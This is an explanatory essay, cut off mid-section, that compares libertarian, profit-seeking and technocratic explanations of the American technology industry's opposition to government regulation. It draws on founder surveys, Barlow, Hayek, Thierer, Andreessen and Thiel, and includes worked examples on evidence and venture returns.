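# Why the technology industry opposes government regulation: libertarian, technocratic and opportunistic explanations

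## What technology companies oppose, and three explanations of why

Since the 1990s, most founders, companies and investors in the American technology industry have argued for light regulation of business. They have held this position from the early web browsers through ride-hailing apps to artificial intelligence (AI), and people who agree on little else in politics share it. Observers disagree about why. Some think the industry's leaders hold libertarian beliefs about markets and the state, some think companies are protecting their profits, and some think technology leaders want to take over part of the work that governments now do.

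### What the stance covers

Regulation means binding government rules on how firms make, sell, price or staff their products and services. For example, a city may cap taxi fares, or a state may require employers to give a reason for firing a worker. Under light-touch regulation, the government writes few rules in advance and leaves courts, competition and voluntary industry codes to deal with harms afterwards. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, measured founders' attitudes to regulation by asking whether the government should regulate Uber like a taxi company, whether the law should treat "gig" workers like regular employees, and whether firing people is too hard.

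Taxation differs from regulation because a tax takes a share of what people earn or own without regulating the product. Someone can think that markets should set prices and wages and also favour redistribution, which is taxing and spending to move income towards people who have less. This was the most common view in the founder survey, where 60.1% chose the statement that government should not tightly regulate business and should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes.

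Founders do not welcome every tax, however. In November 2026 Californians voted down Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave more than $100 million to the committee that opposed it, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The survey questions concerned people making more than $250,000 or $1 million a year, and the typical respondent ran a company of about 100 people. Brin was opposing a tax on wealth, and his own fortune is one of the world's largest. Neither the survey nor Brin's donations reveal much about attitudes to rules on products.

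Antitrust law, which forbids companies to monopolise markets or to merge where the merger would damage competition, divides the industry more than it unites it. Garry Tan heads Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage start-ups. In *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to the US Senate, Tan (2025) praised Europe's Digital Markets Act, which obliges the largest platforms to let other companies' products work with theirs and forbids them to favour their own services. Tan described a start-up whose software could detect faked voices in phone calls. The founders gave the product up because Apple does not let outside apps hear live call audio on the iPhone. Y Combinator had already been among more than 35 technology companies that backed a Senate bill in 2022 to stop platforms favouring their own services, according to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *More Than 35 Tech Companies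 Come Out in Support of Klobuchar-Grassley Legislation*. The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for how Apple and Google run their products, so Tan was asking for regulation, but of other companies.

A company can also want both fewer rules and public money. In October 2025 Lehane (2025), chief global affairs officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote to the White House that government had room to "step back and let markets work, and also lean in". He asked for shorter environmental reviews and quicker permits for power lines and data centres. He also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and to offer manufacturers grants, loans and loan guarantees. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that taxpayers could end up bearing the company's risks. She also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief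 executive, had denied that the company wanted a bail-out.

Public contracts work in a similar way. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (2024), who run a large venture capital firm, attacked federal agencies for their treatment of cryptocurrency and AI companies. They also complained that defence purchasing favours established suppliers, and asked for a government-wide programme to help American technology companies abroad.

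### Who speaks for the industry

The technology industry includes several kinds of actor whose interests in a given rule often conflict. Founders usually keep a large stake in their companies, so their personal beliefs can shape company policy. Incumbents, the established firms with large market shares, face rules that legislators write with their size in mind, and they employ the lawyers to handle those rules. Start-ups have few lawyers and often need an incumbent's app store or operating system to reach customers.

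Venture investors back many young companies and count on a few very large successes to pay for many failures. They therefore have reason to dislike any rule that limits how large a successful company can grow or prevents its sale. This can put them in an awkward position. Andreessen and Horowitz, for example, accuse incumbents of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or regulators that should restrain it, but also object when regulators stop those incumbents from buying start-ups.

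Trade bodies lobby for their members, so it matters which members they represent. When the US government sued Google over its dominance of web search, The App Association, which represents app developers, told the court that breaking up Google's products would burden small developers with more partners, technical specifications and compliance rules. Y Combinator also spoke for small companies but wanted nearly the opposite. It asked the court to open Google's search index and data to rivals, according to Search Engine World's *Y Combinator Files Scathing Amicus Brief*.

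Employees are another distinct group, and their campaign donations long favoured Democrats, as Broockman and colleagues show. Talking Points Memo's *Don't Blame Libs or Progs for Driving Silicon Valley to the Right* argues that management has moved right in recent years, but that it is unclear whether Silicon Valley as a whole has. Readers therefore can't reliably infer what engineers think from a chief executive's speech, or what Apple wants from an investor's essay.

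### How the dispute developed

- 1996: Congress passes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for their users' posts, with exceptions that include copyright and federal crimes.
- 1997: The Clinton administration adopts a light-touch policy for online business in The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*.
- 2012: Google, Wikipedia and other sites ask their visitors to oppose a bill that would make them liable for hosting pirated material, and its support in Congress collapses.
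- About 2017: Critics call on government to regulate Facebook as a utility and to treat Google as a monopoly, demands that Ferenstein described in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*.
- From 2021: Investors and the Biden administration quarrel over cryptocurrency, and disputes over AI laws follow.

A Democratic administration in Washington chose the 1990s policy. Its officials wrote that the internet should develop as "a market driven arena not a regulated industry", and they opposed new taxes on internet commerce as well as new rules. They wanted government to ensure competition, protect intellectual property and privacy, prevent fraud and help settle disputes, but preferred that companies regulate themselves in everything else. Companies that later resisted new rules were therefore often defending an arrangement they already had.

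That arrangement came under strain in the 2010s. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, recalls that Democrats had thought of technology as a "clean" industry, unlike oil or manufacturing, until misinformation and foreign election interference gave them reason to reconsider. By 2023, Malhotra saw growing hostility between the industry and the Biden administration. The administration was suing Google, and its Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was more inclined to regulate.

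### Three accounts of the motive

According to the libertarian account, technology leaders oppose regulation because they think it is wrong, or at least that free exchange nearly always works better. If a driver and a passenger agree on a fare, a rule that forbids the fare overrides the consent of both. On this view, government should enforce contracts, punish force and fraud, and do little more. People who already hold this outlook may be drawn to entrepreneurship, and they would keep the outlook even when it cost them money. A weaker version keeps the enthusiasm for markets without the other libertarian commitments. Ferenstein, in an interview that American Affairs quotes, called Silicon Valley's ideology "pro-market, but it is not pro-liberty", meaning that founders value markets for what individual ambition can do for everybody.

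The opportunistic explanation is that companies follow their commercial interests. They resist rules because rules cost money, delay products and limit what they can charge, and they change their minds when a rule becomes profitable. Talking Points Memo gives a structural version, in which the platforms grew into very large, mature businesses, came into conflict with national regulators, and adopted the usual politics of large businesses. Managers may still sincerely believe what they say about a rule. Their job is to make the company grow, so they notice how a rule hurts the company sooner than how it helps strangers.

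The technocratic explanation is that technology leaders think they and their companies should perform functions now left to the state. This view rests on solutionism, the belief that entrepreneurs using technology are the best means of solving social problems. Founders who hold it object to regulators as slow and badly informed, and think others could make better decisions. They care more about who decides than about how much power the decision-maker has, so they would accept a powerful state if the right people ran it. Data & Society's *What Does Silicon Valley Want?* makes the starkest form of the claim, that the industry "craves state power, not simply government influence", though it offers this as a tentative line of inquiry.

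One person can fit all these descriptions to some degree. Broockman, whose research stresses founders' values, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest surely accounts for some of their views. The useful question is how much each motive explains for different actors.

### What each account predicts

The accounts part company over conduct. The table sets out what technology leaders should do if each is right.

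| | Libertarian account | Opportunistic account | Technocratic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for other industries | Oppose them as firmly as rules for technology | Take little interest, unless the rules affect their own costs or sales | Oppose those that keep technology firms out of a field, such as medicine or transport |
| Subsidies | Reject them, even for their own firms | Seek them | Seek them for projects that technology firms direct |
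| Rules that hurt rivals | Oppose them | Support them | Support them if technology firms help to write or run them |
| Conduct when they hold public power | Shrink the state, including powers that could help their firms | Steer contracts, exemptions and enforcement towards their firms | Keep or enlarge the state's powers and put engineers and software in charge |
| Reaction to a change in profits | Keep the same position | Change position when a rule begins to pay | Keep the same position as long as their public role is secure |

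These are tendencies. A libertarian may take a subsidy because every competitor has one, and an investor with no principles may oppose a rule on banks for fear that software will be regulated next. Some of the comparisons distinguish only two of the three accounts. Lehane's request for loans and Tan's praise of the Digital Markets Act fit badly with strict libertarianism, but either could come from commercial interest or from a conviction that technology companies should build what the country needs. A change in profits is more helpful in these cases, because a person moved by conviction should keep the same position regardless. Only conduct in public office clearly distinguishes all three accounts.

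A statement against regulation does not help to distinguish the three explanations, because all three lead us to expect it. To compare two explanations after a new observation, we divide the probability of the observation under one by its probability under the other, then multiply the earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose that a libertarian founder and a founder who cares only about profit would each criticise a new AI rule nine times in ten. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the odds do not change. Now suppose that a founder asks for a government loan, which the profit-seeker would do eight times in ten and the libertarian once in ten. The odds shift eightfold towards the opportunistic explanation. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a loan application can be stronger evidence of a founder's motives than many manifestos.

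Critics disagree about why Andreessen and Horowitz oppose regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* treats the two investors' essay as an attempt to protect their investments from an agency that acts against false claims about AI. Bakiner thinks that they and their allies want not only to profit from unregulated cryptocurrency but also to abolish technology regulation altogether. The essay is compatible with either view.

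A company's statement can also be weaker evidence of its philosophy when the government asked for it, because companies of any philosophy will send complaints about rules if invited to. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) invited companies and the public to name federal rules that needlessly hinder AI. The deadline was 27 October, the date on Lehane's letter.

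### Motive and truth

Even a full explanation of the industry's motives would not settle whether it is right about regulation. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim true or false merely by where it came from. Suppose the head of a ride-hailing company tells a city council that limiting the number of drivers would lengthen waiting times. The limit would also cost the company money, but that loss has no bearing on waiting times, which depend on riders, drivers and streets. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses a similar case to point out that people can also wrongly accept a claim because of its source. If the executive had argued against the company's interest, the council might admire the courage, but the forecast could still be wrong.

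A speaker's motive matters when only the company has the trip records, because the council must then take somebody's word, and a speaker with money at stake has a reason to pick the favourable figures. If the city publishes the records, the council can check the forecast regardless of who made it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), where he says that the origin of a belief becomes irrelevant only when solid independent evidence supports it.

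On Klement's analysis, wishful thinking is an unreliable way to form beliefs, but it does not regularly produce false ones. Discovering that a claim came from wishful thinking therefore removes a reason to accept it, but gives no reason to believe the opposite. The council would have good grounds to demand the trip records, but not yet to conclude that waiting times would stay the same.

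## The libertarian explanation: consent and markets over state control

Libertarians in and around the technology industry have made three main arguments against state control: people online never consented to it, officials lack the knowledge to exercise it well, and people who dislike it should be free to leave. Each argument can be accepted without the others. Some of the writers who first made them, including an economist and a rock lyricist, had no technology company to protect. This is slight evidence that the beliefs are not just a way to defend profits, although an executive can adopt a sincere writer's argument because it is useful.

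### Consent

John Perry Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, made the consent argument on the day that President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which restricted indecent speech online. Barlow had written lyrics for the Grateful Dead and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties on the internet. His argument has this form:

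1. Governments have just powers only where the governed consent.
2. The people who meet online never gave that consent, and no government asked them for it.
3. They can settle their own conflicts through ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good.
4. Governments therefore have no right to rule cyberspace, and no need to.

Barlow's opening premise comes from the American Declaration of Independence, and few of his readers would have disputed it. His claim that internet users never consented is harder to defend, because he also wrote that they continued to consent to government rule over their bodies, and every user's body is in some country. If a law against fraud binds a woman when she mails a letter, Barlow has to explain why it doesn't bind her when she sends an email. His explanation is that cyberspace lies outside every country's borders. This is more persuasive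 for a conversation among people in ten countries than for a company with an office, employees and a bank account in California.

For ordinary commerce, libertarians therefore rely on a narrower kind of consent, that of the buyer and the seller. A host and a guest may agree on a price for a flat, but the neighbours who hear the noise have not consented. Libertarians usually reply that the neighbours can sue for damages, so the city needs no rule in advance. Lawsuits work well when one person suffers a large loss and knows who caused it, but badly when 10,000 people each lose ten dollars.

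Barlow did not speak for business. He declared that legal concepts of property did not apply online, and accused the "information industries" of trying to own speech. The act he denounced also contained Section 230, the liability shield that large platforms came to depend on. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules but left Section 230 in place, so the industry owes much of its freedom online to Congress and the Court.

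Tim May, a former Intel engineer, thought that governments would lose control whether or not they had a right to it. May (1992) circulated *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, which he had written in 1988 and read aloud at the founding meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group of programmers who promoted encryption. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. May reasoned that it would soon let people trade without learning each other's legal names or leaving a trail. Officials cannot tax or regulate a trade they cannot trace, so only rules that both traders accepted would bind them, and the wish for a good reputation would keep them honest. He conceded that criminals would sell state secrets and stolen goods this way, and that markets for assassination might appear, but thought none of this would stop the technology.

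May's text is mostly a prediction, and a law is not unjust just because police cannot enforce it. The prediction has also come true only in part. Ross Ulbricht built Silk Road, a market of the kind May had described, where people bought illegal drugs anonymously. In *No Exit Opportunities*, Farrell describes Ulbricht's confidence that competition would stop such markets from robbing, spying on or killing their users. Encryption hid many of Ulbricht's customers, but the FBI identified him, arrested him in 2013 and closed the site.

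### Knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek had an objection to state control that would stand even if every citizen consented to it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs the whole economy:

1. Using resources well takes knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a worker with an unusual skill.
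2. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and it changes daily. They cannot send it to a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ.
3. People on the spot can act on what they know, and can learn from prices what they need to know about everybody else.
4. Individuals who trade at market prices should therefore make the decisions.

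Hayek used tin to illustrate how prices work. Tin does the most good when the last tonne is worth as much in one use as in any other, since otherwise someone could gain by moving a tonne to a more valuable use. A planner would have to know the value of tin in every use to find that arrangement. In a market, a maker of cans buys tin until one more tonne would be worth less to her than the price, and a maker of solder does the same. The last tonne each buys is then worth about the price to both of them, although neither knows that the other exists. If a mine closes, the price rises and each of them gives up the least valuable uses without needing to know about the mine.

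Hayek's argument is strong against a planned economy but weaker against a single rule. Setting a limit on lead in paint requires knowledge of chemistry and medicine, and Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. The price of the paint also does not reflect the harm to a child who moves into the house ten years later. His argument still gives regulators a reason to set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it, because the company knows its machines and staff better than they do.

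*Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) applied similar reasoning to inventions. Adam Thierer worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" but did not coin it, as the Institute for Policy Innovation notes. He uses it to mean that people may try new technologies and business models by default, and that society deals with problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as restricting an invention until its developer proves that it will cause no harm.

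Thierer argues that people can learn what a new technology is good for, and what it damages, only by trying it. If the law requires proof of safety first, many trials never happen, and the public does not miss products it has never seen. He also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that caution can be dangerous because a society that blocks new risks may keep old ones that the new technology would have reduced. Thierer adds that people adapt to most inventions and that courts can apply existing law to the harms. He concludes that anyone who wants a restriction should have to show why it is necessary.

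Trial and error is a good policy when errors are small, visible and reversible. Suppose a country admits 100 new products, of which 95 bring a benefit of 1 each and five do harm of 4 each before their makers withdraw them. The country gains 95 minus 20, or 75. If one of the five instead does permanent harm of 200, the result is 95 minus 16 minus 200, a loss of 121. Among Thierer's examples, the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber support his case better than the federal order to 23andMe to stop marketing a $99 home genetic test. A passenger knows at once that a ride was bad, but a patient may act on a false result about a disease long before anyone discovers the mistake.

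Thierer makes an exception where someone can show a compelling case of serious harm. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he distinguished weapons such as armed robots from tools that merely bring new risks, and said excessive caution had destroyed the nuclear power industry. He therefore disagrees with moderate supporters of precaution about how much evidence should justify a rule and who should have to produce it. In the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir define precaution as considering possible harms and acting before certainty is complete, and complain that its opponents present it as hatred of machines. Their definition is closer to most existing law than a requirement to prove the complete absence of harm, which no inventor could meet. Drug regulators, for example, approve medicines with known side effects when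 the benefits are larger.

Writers now use the knowledge argument against AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* holds that Americans are wrong to quarrel over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, because neither knows enough to do it effectively. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* adds that AI changes weekly in response to user signals that no agency could collect. The more moderate *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that new laws are sometimes sensible but holds that "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". Officials' ignorance is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, but a poor reason not to make companies report accidents, since the reports would reduce that ignorance.

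### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, repeats Hayek's argument in a more extreme form. He says that all real information lies with the people closest to the buyer and that the centre "knows nothing". Hayek never went so far, as his concession about scientific experts shows. *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, objects that the claim is true only on an empty definition of "centralized". Large companies also plan from a headquarters, so if the centre knew nothing, Andreessen would have to expect Amazon and Apple to fail.

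The manifesto then departs from Hayek, who admired the price system because it lets people pursue their own ends without agreeing on a common one. Andreessen proposes a common end. He calls for accelerationism, which he defines as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and says that delaying AI that could have prevented deaths is a form of murder. This turns Thierer's presumption in favour of new technology into something like a duty to build it, and someone who believes in that duty could support public programmes that a libertarian would reject.

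His list of ideas he opposes also goes beyond state control. Alongside the precautionary principle and central planning, it includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "social responsibility", which companies often adopt voluntarily. Under the consent argument, a company that pays for an ethics team has done nothing wrong. He says little about regulation itself and names it only in the phrase "regulatory capture".

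Andreessen does not ask for a minimal state either. He says that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research, social welfare and national defence, and sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system for vulnerable people, although he rejects a universal basic income. To show that inventors already serve the public, he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators keep about 2% of the value of a new technology. If that is right, society gains a great deal from innovation on average, but a particular product could still do more harm than good.

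The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks that the manifesto is closer to religion than to politics. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counts 113 uses of "we believe" and identifies faith in technology as its central doctrine. Farrell explains in *The Singularity is Nigh!* that Hayek used the phrase "religion of the engineers" to mock the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who wanted a 21-member Council of Newton to direct the progress of science. In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell suggests that the technology industry has revived this religion but worships markets and AI instead of the state. This is a real departure from Hayek, who praised markets because nobody has to know where they are going.

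### Exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an institution that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and press for change, which he called voice. A shopper who switches supermarkets uses exit, and a citizen who writes to a senator uses voice. Exit appeals to libertarians because it requires nobody else's agreement, so a person who loses a vote can still leave.

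Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, based a political strategy on exit in Cato Unbound's *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009):

1. Freedom is a precondition for the highest good, and is incompatible with confiscatory taxes and totalitarian rule.
2. Voters will not choose it, because capitalism is unpopular with most people.
3. No country is truly free, so emigrating will not help.
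4. New technology can open places where people escape politics altogether.
5. Libertarians should therefore put their effort into building technology instead of winning elections.

Thiel named three such places: the internet, outer space and the ocean. PayPal's founders had hoped to create an online currency beyond any government's control, though Thiel admitted that an escape into a virtual world might be imaginary. He thought settlement in outer space would have to wait until the second half of this century. He considered seasteading, the building of self-governing communities on the ocean, more tentative than the internet but much more realistic than space travel. Cavanaugh (2011), who interviewed him for the libertarian magazine Reason, reported that Thiel had given money to the Seasteading Institute. The donations are better evidence of his beliefs than the essay, because they cost him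 money and promised little commercial return.

As evidence about voters, he cited the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 and the growth of American government since 1920. He partly blamed the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women. After readers protested, he wrote that nobody should lose the vote but that he had little hope that voting would improve things. The industry's own history weakens this premise, since an elected Democratic administration adopted the light-touch internet policy of 1997. Replying in the same debate, the libertarian writer Brian Doherty argued that ordinary persuasion had achieved clear but incremental gains.

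Even if every premise is true, the argument gives Thiel a reason to leave but does not show that people who stay should have fewer rules. Patri Friedman, who promoted seasteading, expected leaving to affect those who stay as well, because successful settlements would compete with existing governments and push them to reform, as a new supermarket pushes an old one to improve. But Hirschman had observed that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so those who remain lose their most effective critics. Leaving a country is also much easier for an investor than for a driver who depends on local customers.

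Others in the industry have wanted a less drastic escape from state control than Thiel's floating states. Wired contrasts his plan with a suggestion by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, that society set aside "some safe places" for testing new things. The network state, a later proposal for countries that begin as online communities, is closer to Thiel's plan.

### Two histories of the belief

Historians disagree about how these ideas reached Silicon Valley. Fred Turner traces them to the counterculture of the 1960s, and above all to Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people who wanted to live independently. According to González's summary of this history in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, Brand and others thought computers could transform their users' inner lives. In a 1972 article for Rolling Stone, Brand celebrated young hackers at Stanford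 who were taking computers out of the hands of experts. In this account, the enemy is any large, impersonal organisation, such as an army, a university or IBM.

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the best-known account of what followed. It describes a mixture of San Francisco's bohemian culture and the free-market economics of the high-tech industry, whose believers, they said, had faith that information technology would make everyone both free and rich. Barbrook and Cameron were British critics who wanted government to play a larger part in the digital economy (Flux, 2023). Barbrook told Schneider (2023) that they wrote the essay to promote a master's course in London and were too busy to do their own research in the Bay Area, so they worked from books, magazines and the internet. Their essay is therefore a good guide to what the industry's enthusiasts were publishing,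 but less so to what its engineers and founders thought. American Affairs argues that it captured the mood after the Cold War more than the culture of technology. Only about a quarter of the founders in the survey wanted a hands-off government.

Becca Lewis, a communications researcher, begins her history with the American right of the 1980s. The central figure in her account, which González also summarises, is George Gilder, an investment writer and Reagan-era conservative who became known for attacking feminism. Gilder believed that entrepreneurs were better prepared to lead the country than politicians, bureaucrats or academics, and thought the purest entrepreneurs were in high technology. His readers in the 1990s included technology executives and venture capitalists.

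The two histories suggest different political instincts. Someone in Brand's tradition would distrust a giant platform as well as a government department, and would object to police surveillance. Someone in Gilder's would mainly want officials to stay out of the entrepreneur's way, and might accept a powerful company or even a powerful state with the right leaders. That second attitude is close to the technocratic account. The same person may draw on both traditions, since Andreessen lists Brand and Gilder together among his "patron saints". Neither history shows that reading such authors made founders oppose regulation, because founders who already disliked it may have picked books that matched their views.

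### Public money, patents and monopoly

Critics often object that the industry cannot consistently reject the state because the state built much of it. The internet grew out of ARPAnet, which the US Defense Department funded, although Barlow told governments that they had not created the wealth of cyberspace. Barbrook and Cameron made this point against the West Coast's libertarians in 1995, adding that military orders had supported Californian electronics firms for decades.

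Libertarians can reply with Thierer's history of ARPAnet. The government barred commercial use of the network until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending email for profit over it was illegal. Online shopping, search engines and social networks appeared only after the ban ended. Libertarians can add that taxpayers had no choice about funding the network, and that paying for a road does not entitle the state to decide what drivers talk about. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks public funding justifies public control, but it does not show that private investors would have built the network.

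Thiel has tried to fund such early work privately. According to Fortune (2014), his Breakout Labs backed scientific start-ups too speculative for ordinary investors or even for government grants. But funding a few small companies does not replace a national research budget, so the objection still counts against the strong claim that technology needs nothing from the state.

A more radical objection comes from within libertarianism. *Hayek's Fatal Conceit*, from the Center for a Stateless Society, argues that governments created modern capitalism by force, for instance by helping landowners enclose farmland that others had used. If present owners got their property through coercion, leaving the market alone does not respect everyone's consent. Most libertarians reply that nobody can undo centuries of injustice and that free exchange is the best rule from now on. This is a practical reply,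 and it makes the consent argument less morally simple.

Patents pose a more specific difficulty for the libertarian explanation. A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor forbid others to make the same thing, even if they thought of it independently. May was consistent in opposing such control and hoped that encryption would cut the "barbed wire" around intellectual property. Companies that denounce regulation but sue over patents are not following him. Some libertarians defend patents on the ground that inventors own the products of their minds, and they can accept the industry's present business model. Others cannot accept it, because they regard patents as privileges and would abolish them.

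Public contracts are easier to defend, because even a libertarian who wants government limited to defence, police and courts expects it to buy equipment. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data software to the military. González notes that immigration agents have also used the company's software to help deport families. Defence work fits a minimal state, but software that makes it easier for officials to track people is harder to reconcile with a philosophy of being left alone, particularly for a man who complained in 2009 of a government that tortured people and imprisoned them over mild drugs.

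Thiel's praise of monopoly seems to be the clearest contradiction in the libertarian explanation. In *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, he advised founders to avoid competition and build a company so good that no other offers a close substitute. Hayek called monopoly a halfway house between competition and central planning, and Andreessen counts monopolies among his enemies. Thiel argues that a creative monopoly differs from one that depends on government favour. He says that customers freely choose the better product, the profits pay for research, and a newer company eventually overtakes the old one, as Apple's phones weakened Microsoft's hold on personal computing. He also remarked that the government grants monopolies through patents while prosecuting others under antitrust law.

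This defence largely succeeds on consent, because a company that wins every customer fairly has coerced nobody. It does not answer Hayek's objection that a single planner lacks other people's knowledge, however the planner came to be in charge. It also leaves the problem of exit, since the start-up that gave up its fake-voice detector could not reach iPhone users through another company. The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a related worry in 1997, when he gave the name cyberlibertarianism to the mixture of enthusiasm for digital life and free-market politics. Vagle explains in *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously* that Winner thought saying cyberspace belonged to "the people" concealed its transfer to private companies. Libertarians answer that anyone can close an account, but nobody can cancel a tax bill. They are right, but the difference shrinks as the number of alternatives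 to a platform falls.

### What else a libertarian would have to oppose

A founder who holds these beliefs cannot apply them only to rules on technology, because all three arguments also count against subsidies. Taxpayers have not individually agreed to pay for a data centre, officials do not know which company will make the best use of the money, and nobody can leave the scheme without leaving the country. Thiel's complaint that Americans had to rescue reckless financial companies applies equally to a loan guarantee for an AI company. Tax credits divide libertarians, since some welcome any reduction in tax. But a credit for AI data centres alone, of the kind Lehane requested, still replaces investors' judgement with officials'.

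Tariffs override the agreement between a domestic buyer and a foreign seller, and they distort the information in prices. If a foreign chip costs $100 and a tariff adds $25, buyers will economise as though chips were scarcer than they are. A consistent libertarian who owned an American chip factory would oppose the tariff even though it raised the factory's profits. Libertarians who accept national defence as a proper role of government may allow exceptions for military supplies, but they then need to limit those exceptions, because almost any advanced product has some military use.

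Rules that hurt rivals are the hardest test of a founder's libertarianism, because the founder may have a real grievance. To be consistent, an established AI company would have to oppose a licence requirement that kept new competitors out, and a start-up would have to oppose a law like Europe's Digital Markets Act that forced Apple to open its phones. The start-up could instead ask Apple for access, build for another phone or try to win Apple's customers. If Apple's position depended partly on patents, a libertarian could also ask the government to narrow them, because that would withdraw a privilege from Apple without giving officials any new power over it.

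## The opportunistic explanation: rules as a cost or an advantage

On the opportunistic account, the technology industry has opposed regulation for thirty years because companies calculated that opposing it was profitable. If the founders of a start-up shut out of the iPhone care only about profit, they will estimate what a rule opening the phone would earn them, subtract the cost of lobbying for it, and lobby if anything is left. They would decide the same way about a tariff, a subsidy or a licence requirement, and they need no opinion about consent or the limits of officials' knowledge.

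### How a rule changes profit

The value of a stake in a young company depends mainly on the chance that the company succeeds, the sum its investors then receive, and the number of years they wait. It also depends on the discount rate, which is the yearly return that investors demand for tying up their money:

Value today = chance of success × payout ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose a start-up has built an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer, and a new law requires a health regulator to approve such apps. The company has to pay for trials, lawyers and record-keeping, which leaves less money for its product. It also has to pay salaries while it waits for approval, so the delay adds years without income and lowers its chance of survival.

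The law may also make the company liable for cancers that the app misses. If one customer in 100,000 wins $1 million in court, the average cost is only $10 a customer, which the company can add to its price. But a single judgment that a large company would hardly notice could bankrupt a start-up. The law may limit the business model too, for instance by forbidding the company to sell customers' data to insurers, which reduces the payout even if the app succeeds. Finally, a rule can stop a larger company from buying the start-up, so the investors have to find another way to turn their shares into money.

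Rules can also help a company, since patients may trust an approved app more than an unapproved one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a financial-sector programme whose participants' funding rose by 15%. It also cites the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental standards prompt innovations worth more than the cost of compliance. The financial example is weak evidence about ordinary rules, because companies that choose to join a programme expect to gain from it. If the Porter hypothesis is true of a particular rule, companies that oppose that rule have misjudged their own interest.

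### Why an investor might prefer a tax to a delay

Venture investors are unusually sensitive to time. Their funds traditionally last ten years, according to *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025), and the managers try to make each company as valuable as possible within five to seven years. Managers typically keep 20% of the profits and charge a yearly fee of about 2% of the money that pension funds, universities and others have committed. A manager who returns the money late will find it harder to raise the next fund.

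An invented example shows how much a delay can cost. An investor owns a stake that has a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion in seven years and is otherwise worthless. The expected payout is $50 million. At a discount rate of 20%, $1 invested now has to grow to about $3.58 in seven years, so the stake is worth $50 million divided by 3.58, or about $14.0 million, today.

| Invented case | Expected payout | Years to wait | Value today | Loss |
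|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule or tax | $50 million | 7 | $14.0 million | – |
| A rule that causes a two-year delay | $50 million | 9 | $9.7 million | 31% |
| A 20% tax on the proceeds | $40 million | 7 | $11.2 million | 20% |

The investor could therefore prefer the tax to the delay out of self-interest alone. At this discount rate, a delay of about 15 months would cost the investor as much as the tax. A rule that lowered the chance of success from 5% to 4% would also cost exactly as much.

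The result depends on the investor's discount rate. At 10%, the two-year delay would reduce the value by only about 17%, and the investor should prefer the delay. The example also assumes that the whole company is delayed, and a rule that delayed one product out of five would do less harm.

The most common view in the founder survey combined light regulation with taxes on the wealthy. A selfish investor could favor this combination after calculating their own financial gain, even though it seems principled because the respondents accepted a cost to themselves. The example doesn't show that founders reason this way, and the survey asked about taxes on high incomes, not on the sale of a company.

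### Selling the company

Investors in a private company can seldom sell their shares whenever they like. They usually wait until a larger company buys it or it sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Investors call either event an exit, a different sense of the word from Hirschman's. Merger control, the part of antitrust law that covers takeovers, affects these investors because officials can sue to stop a takeover.

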